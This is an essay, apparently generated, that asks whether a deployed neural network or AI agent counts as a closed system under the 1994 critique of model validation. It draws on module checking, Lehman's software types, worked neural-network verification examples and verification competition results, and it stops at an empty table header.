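# Whether a deployed neural network is an open system in the model-validation sense

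## The validation critique, its exception for closed systems, and the argument about neural networks

A numerical model is a set of equations that a computer solves to represent something in the world, such as an aquifer or the climate. Model validation means finding out how far people can rely on such a model, and scientists have argued for decades about whether "validation" is the right word for it. The argument developed around the earth sciences, but it also bears on neural networks, the learned programs behind modern artificial intelligence (AI). No geologist has a complete description of an aquifer, but the developers of a neural network have a complete record of every number in it, and mathematicians can prove theorems about it. The developers then connect the network to users, tools and other programs of which nobody has a complete record. Whether a proof about the network is still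 useful then depends on what the critics of validation meant by a closed system.

### The 1994 critique

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), published in *Science*, is the best-known critique of the word "validation". At the time, governments were using models to forecast the climate and to predict how radioactive waste might spread from a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and modellers routinely described their results as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes and colleagues pointed out that to verify something is to show that it is true, and held that it is "impossible to demonstrate the truth of any proposition, except in a closed system".

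In their example, an author says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but someone checks and finds the author out, so the statement looks false. Later it turns out that the author left because of a death in the family. The author had truthfully stated an intention, but the statement was incomplete because it made no allowance for extenuating circumstances.

As a point of logic, this is less rigorous than it sounds, because q follows from "p entails q" and "p" in any system. The trouble in the example is that the author had only "p entails q, other things being equal", not a true "p entails q", and nobody can list all the other things. Oreskes and colleagues say much the same in a note that mentions an implicit *ceteris paribus* clause.

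The validation critique makes an exception for closed systems. A system is closed, in their sense, when someone has established each of its components independently and knows each to be correct. They think only purely formal structures, such as proofs in logic and mathematics, demonstrably meet this standard, because the symbols in a proof have fixed meanings that no measurement can change.

Models of nature fall short of the standard in several ways. A groundwater model needs the porosity and conductivity of the rock throughout a region. Hydrologists have only scattered samples, usually taken at a much smaller scale than the metres or kilometres that one element of the model spans. Measurements also depend on assumptions, for instance that the minerals and the surrounding water have reached equilibrium. If the model's output disagrees with observation, the modeller may be unable to tell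 which assumption is wrong. Agreement is in a way a worse problem, since a quite different model might have produced the same output, or two errors might have cancelled out.

Oreskes and colleagues allow *validation* a weaker meaning than verification. A valid argument is free of obvious errors of logic, and by analogy a valid model is internally consistent and free of known or detectable flaws. A generic computer code might qualify as valid in this sense, but its results for a particular site do not, since they are only as good as the data and assumptions used. The US Department of Energy used a much stronger definition of validation, determining that a code or model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", which Oreskes and colleagues consider impossible even in theory.

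Modellers can obtain *confirmation*, meaning observations that agree with a model's predictions. But inferring that a model is true because its predictions came out right is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Suppose an author will stay home and work on a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home working cannot conclude that it is raining, because the author might also do this in good weather. More agreements, and more varied ones, make a model more probable but never certain. A good record also does not guarantee accurate predictions in the future, since natural systems change. A note in the paper cites a review of five cases in which hydrologists checked old forecasts, and in none of them had the model predicted the future accurately.

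The critique accepts that numerical models "may contain closed mathematical components", which people may be able to verify, just as they may be able to verify an algorithm within a computer program (though a note refers to the philosopher James Fetzer, who had attacked the whole idea of program verification). Verifying a component does not verify the whole model. A programmer can usefully check that a numerical solver reproduces a known exact solution, but this does not show that either solution corresponds to any actual rock or water. In a single sentence near the end of the article, Oreskes and colleagues write that the same is no doubt true of many biological, economic and "artificial intelligence models". They offer no separate argument for including AI.

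The article became a standard reference, with over 1,800 citations by August 2019 according to Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020). In a 2007 report, the US National Academies called the case against validation persuasive and gave "evaluation" as the contemporary term. Others disagreed with the critique. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) compares it to results in the mathematics of complexity according to which most complex systems can be predicted only by letting them run. It argues that such sweeping statements have almost no practical value and that validation is possible "to some degree". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because validation to some degree is close to what the critique calls confirmation.

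Parker argues that it makes little sense to try to confirm a model, because modellers usually simplify it on purpose and know from the outset that it is false in places. Parker would have them test whether the model is adequate for a purpose. Adequacy depends jointly on the thing represented, the goal, the user, the method of use and the background circumstances.

### Networks, language models and agents

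A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers and passes it through layers of simple units to produce another list. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With that rule, a unit with inputs a and b and weights 0.5 and −1 returns 0.5a − b, or zero if that is negative. Inputs of 4 and 1 give 1. Inputs of 2 and 3 give a total of −2, so the unit returns 0.

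Developers set the weights of a large network by training it, not by choosing them by hand. They run the network on examples and measure how far its outputs are from the ones they want, then an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Afterwards they normally leave the weights fixed while people use the network, until they release an updated version. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the trained network as f(x; θ), where x is the input, a list of n real numbers, and θ is the list of weights, now constants. The output is a list of m real numbers.

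Because f is completely specified, it is a candidate for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the output of the toy unit above never exceeds 0.5, since 0.5a is at most 0.5 and subtracting b cannot raise it. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Like ordinary programs, networks "follow a precise sequence of instructions", according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), so they can in principle be verified in this way.

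The same notes give two cautions. Someone must first write a specification, an exact statement of correct behaviour, and anyone who could write a complete one would probably not need a neural network. The methods must also handle networks that can have millions of weights. The largest language models have far more.

A language model is a network whose inputs and outputs represent text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer giving its position in a fixed vocabulary. The network takes the sequence so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Generating a paragraph takes a hundred or more passes through the network, all with the same weights.

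On its own, this procedure produces only text. Further software turns the model into an agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the user's computer and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that the software treats as a command, for example to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software carries out the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until an output contains no tool call.

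*How the agent loop works*, documentation from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent's first output is a command to run the tests, and three fail. Its second is a command to read the two relevant files. In its third, it edits one file and reruns the tests, which pass. Its fourth reports success. The network's weights stayed the same throughout, but its input changed. Part of that input came from the user's own files, which the network's developers had no record of, and part came from the agent's own edit, whose effect returned as the next test result.

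The deployed system includes the network, the hardware, the surrounding software, the instructions, the tools, any stored memory, the users and any other agents involved. The network's environment is everything outside it that supplies its inputs or reacts to its outputs.

### Two roles for a network

Scientists often use a network as a model of something else. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, trained a weather-forecasting network, AIFS ENS, on reconstructions of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2017 and eight more recent years of its own analyses. It uses the network for operational forecasts and moved to version 2 on 12 May 2026. Such a network represents the atmosphere as a groundwater model represents an aquifer, and the validation critique applies to it with little change. Training takes the place of calibration, the hydrologists' term for tuning a model until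 it matches past data.

Neural networks also face the problem of non-uniqueness that Oreskes and colleagues described, in which the same result fits more than one explanation. One group of researchers assessed AI forecasts of record-breaking weather and concluded that the networks have a structural weakness in conditions beyond their training data. *Beyond the record* (2026) offers another explanation. The networks each gave a single forecast, not a range of outcomes with probabilities, and even a perfect forecast of the average will fall short if the evaluators look only at cases that turned out extreme. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper on learned models in science, still cites the article by Oreskes and colleagues.

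In its other role, a network does not represent anything else, and the thing to predict is its own behaviour, such as whether a coding agent will delete files that the user wants to keep or whether a chatbot will give out a customer's address. Parker's objection to confirming models that everyone knows to be false does not apply here, because the network is not a simplified picture of anything. The contrast with geology is also sharpest in this role. Oreskes and colleagues remark in a note that one would have to mine out the region to know an aquifer's parameters perfectly, whereas a developer can read a network's parameters from a file. They also mention artificial intelligence models in passing, in a list with biological and economic ones, but this reads most naturally as a remark about networks and programs that represent something else. It does not settle what to say about a network that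 is itself the object of study.

### The argument in five steps

For that second role, the case against relying on the exception runs as follows.

1. Verification is possible only for claims about closed systems.
2. A neural network with fixed weights is a closed system.
3. The behaviour that people need to predict is that of the deployed system.
4. The deployed system is not closed.
5. So the closed-system exception does not cover the predictions that matter.

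Step 1 is the validation critique. Step 2 applies its exception for closed systems to networks. This simplifies a little, because Szász and colleagues stress that real computers round numbers and may add them in varying order, so verifying the function f is a different problem from verifying the network that actually runs. Step 3 concerns what people want to know. Someone who gives an agent access to a company's files cares what happens to the files, and Parker's account of adequacy, which considers users and circumstances, also supports this step. For step 4, the coding session above is enough evidence to begin with. Agents also make it harder to finish checking a system before people start to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing standards assume fairly distinct stages of development, validation and deployment, and that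 agents that act over many steps with little supervision blur the boundaries.

The conclusion follows from steps 1, 3 and 4 alone. Step 2 is a concession that explains why anyone might have expected the critique not to apply to networks.

The five steps are a reconstruction, and each of the closest published arguments differs from them somewhere. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019), written at the engineering company Bosch about self-driving vehicles, comes close to steps 3 and 4. Poddey and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, its context and its technical realization, and they argue that nobody can give a formally complete description of any of the three on a public road. They use "verification" for comparing descriptions that could, at least in principle, be complete, so engineers may verify a vehicle against its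 specification and still find that it fails its purpose. However, they do not make the concession in step 2. They argue that the realization cannot be completely described either, because a complex system's behaviour emerges from the interplay of its parts. For a network with fixed weights, that seems too strong as a claim about the function, which is written down in full, but fair as a claim about a usable summary of what the function will do.

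Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) is closer still. It argues, against researchers who hope to prove advanced AI safe, that proofs apply to symbol systems and not to engineered systems in the physical world. Dickson's reasons are mostly about physics and biology: there is no complete set of rules for a human body, and nobody could measure its initial state well enough to apply one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. These arguments are about harm to bodies and societies, but for the five-step argument, a user's unread files are enough to raise doubts about closure.

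The other side has not conceded. One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposals are narrower than the ones Dickson attacks, and gave the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, a leading advocate of such proofs, agreed with most of the specific comments in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* but drew different conclusions, partly because AI systems are likely to become much more mathematically sophisticated. Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, would outlaw artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds. Tegmark's example is a network that had learned to add. An automated tool converted the learned method into ordinary program code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. The result is striking, but addition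 lies wholly inside the closed-system exception, so the example does not affect steps 3 and 4.

A more direct objection to the conclusion is that "closed" may not mean the same thing in steps 1 and 4. Computer scientists have their own usage, in which a system is open if it exchanges signals with an environment. A system can be open in that sense while a particular claim about it depends on nothing unknown. Suppose the software around a language model cuts off every reply at 1,000 tokens. Provided the software runs as written, no reply is longer than that, whatever users type, and the proof needs no information about them. Few of the things people want to know about an agent can be proved with so little information. Whether it will repair a program without breaking anything else depends on the program, everything connected to it, and what its owner would count as broken.

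## What "closed" and "open" mean

Hydrologists, philosophers and computer scientists all distinguish closed systems from open systems, but they define the terms differently. The five-step argument works only if steps 1 and 4 use the same definitions.

### Knowledge and isolation

In the validation critique, whether a system is closed depends on what people know about it. Oreskes and colleagues describe several gaps in this knowledge, including unknown parameters, untested assumptions and the detail that modellers lose by averaging. Groundwater models, for example, use an average rate of flow through a block of rock, which is never the same as the pattern of velocities in the individual pores. Even the data are partly inferred, since an instrument that measures a mineral's chemical composition relies on built-in assumptions about interference. Experience can justify many such assumptions,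 but nobody can establish in advance how far they will hold in a new study.

In a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes sorts the gaps into three kinds. Modellers may have framed the problem wrongly, their equations may not fit the natural process well, or their numbers may not represent it well. An old astronomical test shows how a wrong framing can go unnoticed. After Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun, astronomers looked for the shift in the stars' apparent positions between winter and summer that his theory predicted. They found none, and many rejected the theory. Their reasoning was sound, but they had assumed that the stars were near enough for their instruments to detect the shift.

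Roy Bhaskar, the philosopher who founded critical realism, used "closed" to describe a condition of the world, not of anyone's knowledge. In an interview published by Critical Realism Network (2005), he described an experiment as an artificially closed system, in which scientists try to study one mechanism by excluding all the others. He gave closure two conditions: nothing outside interferes, and the inner structure of the things involved stays constant. When both hold, the same cause is regularly followed by the same effect. A pendulum in a vacuum chamber nearly meets both conditions. An outdoor pendulum with a rusting rod meets neither, because the wind interferes with it and its structure is changing.

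Bhaskar then used this analysis to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Spurrett's *Bhaskar on Open and Closed Systems* (2000) critically examines that argument, but one can accept the two conditions without accepting the argument.

A system can be closed in Bhaskar's sense and still be open in the model-validation sense. A sealed drum of wet sand, kept at a constant temperature, very nearly meets Bhaskar's definition of closed, but a hydrologist who doesn't know how the grains are packed still cannot verify a model of the water in it. Isolation helps with verification only if people know they have achieved it, and as Oreskes points out, even in a laboratory scientists have to assume that their controls work. A network's fixed weights meet Bhaskar's condition of constant structure, but its users do not, because they learn from one conversation to the next.

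### Verifying open systems

Computer scientists usually define "closed" and "open" in terms of interaction. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited*, call a system closed if its own state completely determines its behaviour, and open if its behaviour depends on interaction with an environment. They credit the distinction to Harel and Pnueli's *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (1985). In their formal version, a system consists of states, permitted steps between states, and variables, some of which may be inputs. The system is closed if it has no input variables and open otherwise. Nearly every useful program is open by this test, and computer scientists routinely prove things about such programs.

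In model checking, a program works through a finite model of a system to determine whether the system has a stated property. Engineers write the property in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to open systems in *Module checking* (1996). Module checking determines whether a system has the property in combination with every possible environment. *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems*, a later paper on program verification, describes this as a game that the system plays against its environment.

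Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches to an endless line of people. Some people like both, some only ham and some only cheese, and their choices determine which of the machine's possible steps happen. Each possible line is a different environment. Formally, an environment is a rule that permits or blocks each possible next step based on the visible history so far.

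Suppose the designer wants to prove that the machine never serves ham to someone who asked for cheese. The designer only needs to check one environment, the "maximal" one, which blocks nothing. Any actual line of people only removes some of the possible histories, so it cannot introduce a mistake if none of them contains one. For properties that must hold in every history, checking an open system against all environments therefore takes no more computation than checking a closed one.

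Possibilities are harder to check. Suppose the designer wants to prove that, whatever has happened so far, the machine may still serve ham later. That is true in the maximal environment but false if nobody in the line likes ham, so the checker must also consider restrictive environments. *Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) works out how hard this is for CTL, a temporal logic that can express possibilities. Ordinary model checking for CTL takes time proportional to the size of the system multiplied by the length of the property. Module checking for CTL is EXPTIME-complete, which means that in the worst case the time grows exponentially. For CTL\*, a richer logic, it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow as the exponential of an exponential. For example, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 10 has 309 digits.

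This is less of a problem in practice because, for CTL, the exponential growth is in the length of the property, which is often short. For a fixed property, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Kupferman and colleagues also found that existing tools handle the most commonly used properties correctly or need only easy adjustments. Checking is harder if the system has internal variables that its environment cannot see. The people in the line cannot see whether the ham is fresh, so their choices cannot depend on it, and the checker must exclude every environment where their choices do. The time then grows exponentially with the size of the system too, and Kupferman and Vardi call the problem "rather intractable".

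This is a serious objection to step 1, the premise that only claims about closed systems can be verified. Computer scientists have verified open systems for decades, and "every possible environment" seems to cover anything a user might do.

But it covers only what the formal model can express. The people in the sandwich line can choose ham or cheese, but the model has no variables for unplugging the machine, kicking it or feeding it foreign coins. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) makes the same point with an electronic circuit built for inputs of 0 and 1. An improper input voltage of 1/2 may put the output out of range too, so whoever specifies the circuit's environment has to rule such voltages out. The paper also allows a proof to use an additional formula, which may state a law of nature or an assumption about how reality translates into the formalism. The proof does not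 show whether that formula is true.

Module checking therefore does not refute step 1. The designer has completely defined the set of possible environments as a mathematical object, and the result is a theorem about that set. The sandwich machine is open in the interaction sense, but the claim that the checker proves about it is closed in the validation sense, so the claim falls under the critique's exception.

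This reply makes step 4 harder to defend. The proof about ham and cheese needs no information about the users, and neither does the 1,000-token limit on a language model's replies. Supporters of the argument therefore need more than the observation that a deployed network has users and nobody knows what they will type. Language models are a favourable case here, because every message arrives as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a formal model can represent any message. Step 4 has to rest on unknowns such as whether the message is true or what people will do with the answer, which the formal model cannot represent without further assumptions.

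Designers who know something about the environment can use it in the proof. They might know, for example, that the sandwich machine is in a vegetarian village. Abadi and Lamport write such specifications as an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the system. If the environment has satisfied the assumption up to some moment, the system must satisfy the guarantee up to that moment and for one step beyond it.

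Guarantees of this form do not always combine, even when all the parts are known. Abadi and Lamport consider two processes that each start with the value 0 and repeatedly copy the other's value. Each can guarantee that its value will always be 0 provided the other's is, and together they do stay at 0. Each can also guarantee that its value will eventually be 1 provided the other's will, but together they never reach 1, because each only ever copies a 0. The first pair of guarantees combines because a violation would have to happen at a definite moment, and neither process can be the first to leave 0. This reasoning does not extend to the second pair, because there is no definite moment at which a process violates a guarantee to reach 1 eventually.

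### Programs that become part of the world

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how IBM developed its software in the late 1960s, came to the question through software maintenance. He wanted to know why programmers never finish, and in 1980 he proposed dividing programs into three types. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarizes them with examples.

An S-type program has a complete formal specification, which alone determines whether the program is correct. A program that finds the lowest common multiple of two whole numbers is S-type. A P-type program solves a problem that may be possible to state exactly but can only be solved approximately. Lehman's example is chess. The rules are complete, and in principle a program could find the best move by listing every way the game could continue and working backwards from the results. There are far too many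 continuations for any computer to do this, so programmers use approximations and judge them by how well the program plays.

An E-type program mechanizes a human or social activity, as operating systems and stock-trading software do. Using it changes people's habits and expectations, and so changes the activity it was written for. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a commentary with the same title as Lehman's article, quotes his remark that such a program "has become a part of the world it models". Lehman concluded that an E-type program may be formally correct but useless, or may violate its specification and still satisfy everybody. An agent that repairs software is E-type because it does a job that people used to do, and its edits change the files it will read next.

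Lehman also thought that programmers can always keep dividing a P-type or E-type program until every module is S-type. This resembles the validation critique's concession about closed mathematical components. In both cases, correct parts do not guarantee a satisfactory whole.

According to Middlesex University, where Lehman later worked, Lehman defined a "software uncertainty principle" in 1988. It states that nobody can guarantee that the results of running an E-type program will be satisfactory. Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

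1. The part of the world in which the program operates has an unlimited number of attributes.
2. The program deals with a limited number of them.
3. For every attribute left out, the program embodies at least one assumption, typically that the attribute does not matter.
4. The world changes, and some of these assumptions become false.
5. Nobody can know in advance which ones, or how much harm will result.

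One of their examples is the ambulance dispatch system that failed in London in 1992. Its designers had implicitly assumed that drivers could operate a complicated interface while driving. Another is the Ariane 5 rocket, lost on its first flight in June 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and a number that had always been small enough on Ariane 4's trajectory was too large on Ariane 5's for the space allotted to it.

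The principle is weaker than its name suggests. Lehman and Ramil describe their argument as an outline that awaits formal definitions. They report tracing every failure they had recently examined to an unjustified or outdated assumption, but one can describe almost any failure that way afterwards. An unlimited number of assumptions also doesn't imply that an important one will fail. Most are as safe as the assumption, in Oreskes's example, that a model of predators and prey in the Serengeti can leave out the colour of the author's bedroom.

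Lehman's work adds the effect of time, which the critique of groundwater models mentions only briefly. In *An Approach to a Theory of Software Evolution*, Lehman and Ramil explain that when programmers leave a property of the world out of a specification, they declare it to be of no concern, which does no harm as long as the world stays the same. A change in the world can therefore make a program unsatisfactory even if its code stays the same. Similarly, keeping a network's weights fixed preserves the function but does not keep the developers' domain assumptions true.

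### Five examples

Even a simple system can be open in one sense and closed in another. In the validation sense, whether it is open also depends on which claim someone wants to verify, so the table includes example claims.

| Case | Validation sense | Bhaskar's sense | Interaction sense | Lehman's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting algorithm | Closed for "it puts any finite list in order" | Not applicable to a mathematical procedure | Closed once it has its list | S |
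| Pocket calculator in use | Closed for the arithmetic, open for "the display will be right" | Nearly closed while the battery and circuits last | Open, because it waits for key presses | S for the arithmetic, E as part of a shop's accounts |
| Chess program | Closed for "its code selects only legal moves", open for "it will beat this player" | Open if the player is part of the system, since players learn | Open, because it responds to moves | P |
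| Thermostat | Closed for the switching rule, open for "the room will stay warm" | Open, because someone may open a window | Open, because it reads the temperature | E, with an S-type rule inside |
| Aquifer | Open for nearly any claim about its flow | Open, because of rain, wells and chemical change | Open, because it exchanges water with its surroundings | Not a program, though a simulation of it is P |

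The aquifer is the only case that is open in every sense that applies to it, which may be why earth scientists could write about open systems without separating the senses. Once a simulation of the aquifer has its data, it can run without further input, so it is closed in the interaction sense, though its results remain open in the validation sense. The chess program is open in the interaction sense because it depends on its opponent at every turn, but it is closed in the validation sense because a programmer can prove that its code selects only legal moves.

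Chess also shows that a closed claim may be impossible to verify in practice. Whether a move is the best one in a given position depends only on the rules, which are fully known, so the claim is as closed as any in arithmetic. But for most positions nobody can settle it, because the search is too long. Critics of the five-step argument therefore cannot assume that every closed claim can be verified with the time and computers available.

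### Does the critique prove too much?

The calculator poses a problem for the validation critique. It is a theorem that 2 + 2 = 4, but whether a calculator will display 4 also depends on the battery, the circuits and the keys that someone presses, and nobody can establish all of that beyond doubt. By the strict definition, then, a calculator in use is an open system, and nobody can verify what it will display. Oreskes and colleagues would accept this, since they write that people can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind. Oreskes even concedes that a card game, a standard example of a closed system, is not closed, because players know exactly which cards are in the deck but have to assume that no one is cheating.

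The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms of the usual kind, if it is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some statements undecided. This is no reason to doubt the statements that mathematicians do prove in it. One note in the 1994 article therefore overstates the problem when it says that Gödel questioned whether verification is possible even in closed systems.

If everything physical is open, then calling a deployed network open doesn't distinguish it from any other physical system. A calculator would be open too, yet people reasonably rely on calculators to do their taxes. Openness in this sense therefore can't explain why a calculator is so much more dependable than a coding agent.

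Openness can be treated as a matter of degree. The 1994 definition does not allow for this, because it requires every component to be known to be correct, but Oreskes's later essay does. She writes that the less people know about a system, the more open their model of it will be, and that an open model is not necessarily a bad one. It is less clear how to measure the degree. Counting assumptions will not work if, as Lehman and Ramil hold, every program used in the world embodies an unlimited number of them. Adding detail to a model does not reliably make it less open either, because each new parameter may itself be inaccurate. Oreskes cites O'Neill's 1973 analysis of models that track radioactive substances through ecosystems. Adding variables reduced the systematic bias but increased the uncertainty, because measurement errors accumulated. It seems better to ask how likely each assumption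 is to fail and how much the claim depends on it.

Most writers apply "closed" and "open" to objects or models, but the table suggests that in the validation sense the words apply to claims, taken together with their assumptions. Oreskes gives the example that a straight line is the shortest distance between two points. Most people would agree, but the claim assumes a flat surface. On a globe, the shortest route is an arc of a great circle. The unqualified claim is therefore open. Adding "on a flat surface" closes it by making it a theorem of Euclidean geometry, although nothing about lines, surfaces or the Earth has changed.

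Anyone can close a claim by turning whatever they do not know into a condition. For example, an engineer can prove that if the circuits work as designed and the user presses the right keys, the display will show 4. Abadi and Lamport's pairs of assumptions and guarantees are a disciplined version of this method. But a claim closed this way can also be useless. "If the agent does nothing harmful, no harm will come of using it" is true, but the only way to check the condition is to wait and see whether the agent does harm.

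A conditional proof is worth having when people can check the condition independently of the result. They can do this for a calculator, because manufacturers test the chips, the same few circuits have performed the same operations an enormous number of times, and users can see which keys they have pressed. Correct arithmetic is also nearly everything people want from a calculator. For a coding agent, the condition would have to cover the contents of files that nobody has read through and the plans of people who will edit them next week. The calculator comes much closer to the standard of a proof in logic, though neither meets it.

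This answers the objection, but it also changes the argument. Step 1 should be that a proof establishes a claim only under the assumptions it uses. Step 4 should be that the claims people care about most for a deployed network require assumptions that are hard to check and liable to fail. Step 4 is then no longer true by definition. It may hold for one claim about a network and not for another, so anyone defending it has to show which assumptions each claim needs.

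## What can be proved about a network with fixed weights

Step 2 of the argument is the concession that a network with fixed weights is a closed system. This matters only if people can prove useful claims about such networks. They have proved many about small networks and very few about language models. Better tools would narrow this gap, but some of it comes from limits that apply to every possible tool.

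### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a function f, a set D of inputs and a property P. The claim is that f(x) has property P for every x in D. An input in D whose output lacks P is a counterexample.

People can rarely write a complete specification of a network's job, so researchers prove narrower properties. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes several. The most studied is robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the result. For a photograph of a cat, D might be every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, and P might be that "cat" still gets the highest score. Another property is consistency. For example, a network that describes scenes should never report that A is on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A.

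Testing cannot settle such claims because there are too many inputs to try. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a tiny image can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10^1465 possible images.

Verification programs, or verifiers, analyze whole sets of inputs at once. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. One that is also complete will prove or disprove every property it is given, if it has enough time, whereas an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown".

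### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

Let D be all pairs of inputs between 0 and 1, and let P be the property that y is at least 0.

The simplest method is to compute interval bounds, a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity in turn. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is the lowest h1 minus the highest h2, which is −1. This proves that y ≥ −1, but it doesn't prove P. The bound is loose because the calculation ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. The two extremes can't occur together, since h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h2 is 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.

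Linear bounds keep some of that information, because they are formulas in x1 and x2 instead of single numbers. On D the sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so h1 is exactly x1 + x2. The graph of h2 against x1 − x2 bends at 0 but never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Substituting gives y ≥ x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/2. The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0, so y ≥ −1/2, which is better but still not enough.

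Splitting D into two cases completes the proof. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0. If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0. The two cases cover D, so P holds throughout D.

A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the unit. If it cuts D into squares of side w and applies interval bounds to each, it proves y ≥ −w. With 10,000 squares of side 0.01 it proves y ≥ −0.01, but no finite number of squares is enough to prove y ≥ 0. The method suits networks with few inputs, because halving the range of every input makes 32 pieces for five inputs and 2^3072 pieces for 3,072 colour values.

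Solver-based methods search for a counterexample to the property. The verifier lists the conditions a counterexample must satisfy: both inputs lie between 0 and 1, y = h1 − h2, and y < 0. For each unit it adds a choice between two alternatives, which for h2 are "x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and h2 = x1 − x2" and "x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0". A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all the conditions, and it either finds a counterexample or proves the property by establishing that none exists. Once the solver has chosen an alternative for every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard algorithms solve quickly. Some solvers also record each combination of choices that led to a contradiction so that they don't try it again.

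The proof applies only inside D. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, which is outside D, h1 is 0, h2 is 1 and y is −1. The theorem is still true, but the network also computes outputs for inputs outside D, and its weights don't specify where D ends. Anyone who relies on y ≥ 0 has to make sure by other means that x2 never becomes negative.

### How the number of cases grows

The example has two units but needed only two cases instead of four, because h1 is off at only one corner of D, where the formula x1 + x2 gives 0 anyway. Each unit that switches within D can double the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, twenty give up to about a million, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90.

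The best verifiers avoid most of these with branch and bound. They compute linear bounds for the whole of D. If the bounds are too loose to settle whether the property holds, they split on one unit, compute tighter bounds for each half, drop any half in which the property is now certain, and repeat on the rest. The amount of computation depends on how soon the bounds become tight enough.

The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network represents the function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built ReluSplitter, a tool that converts a network into another that computes exactly the same function but has more units that switch within D. The property is just as true of the new network but harder to prove.

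The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 networks. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, such as a left turn, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Guy Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties for these networks and applied Reluplex, a solver they published in 2017. One kind of property, in Albarghouthi's summary, is that the network should advise a right turn if another aircraft approaches from the left.

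Some of these proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Checking the same properties is now routine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 combinations, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47.

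### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared their verifiers at VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Each question, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. A tool that reports a counterexample must supply it. The organizers then run the network on the counterexample with a fixed version of the software, because borderline results can differ between systems.

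*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 25 benchmarks (sets of instances), on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Nine benchmarks were in an "extended" track because fewer than half of the participants voted to include them in the main track. By 2026, seven of those nine had moved to the main track, which then had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances.

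The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the main track's instances, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table gives the winner's results on seven of the benchmarks.

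| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
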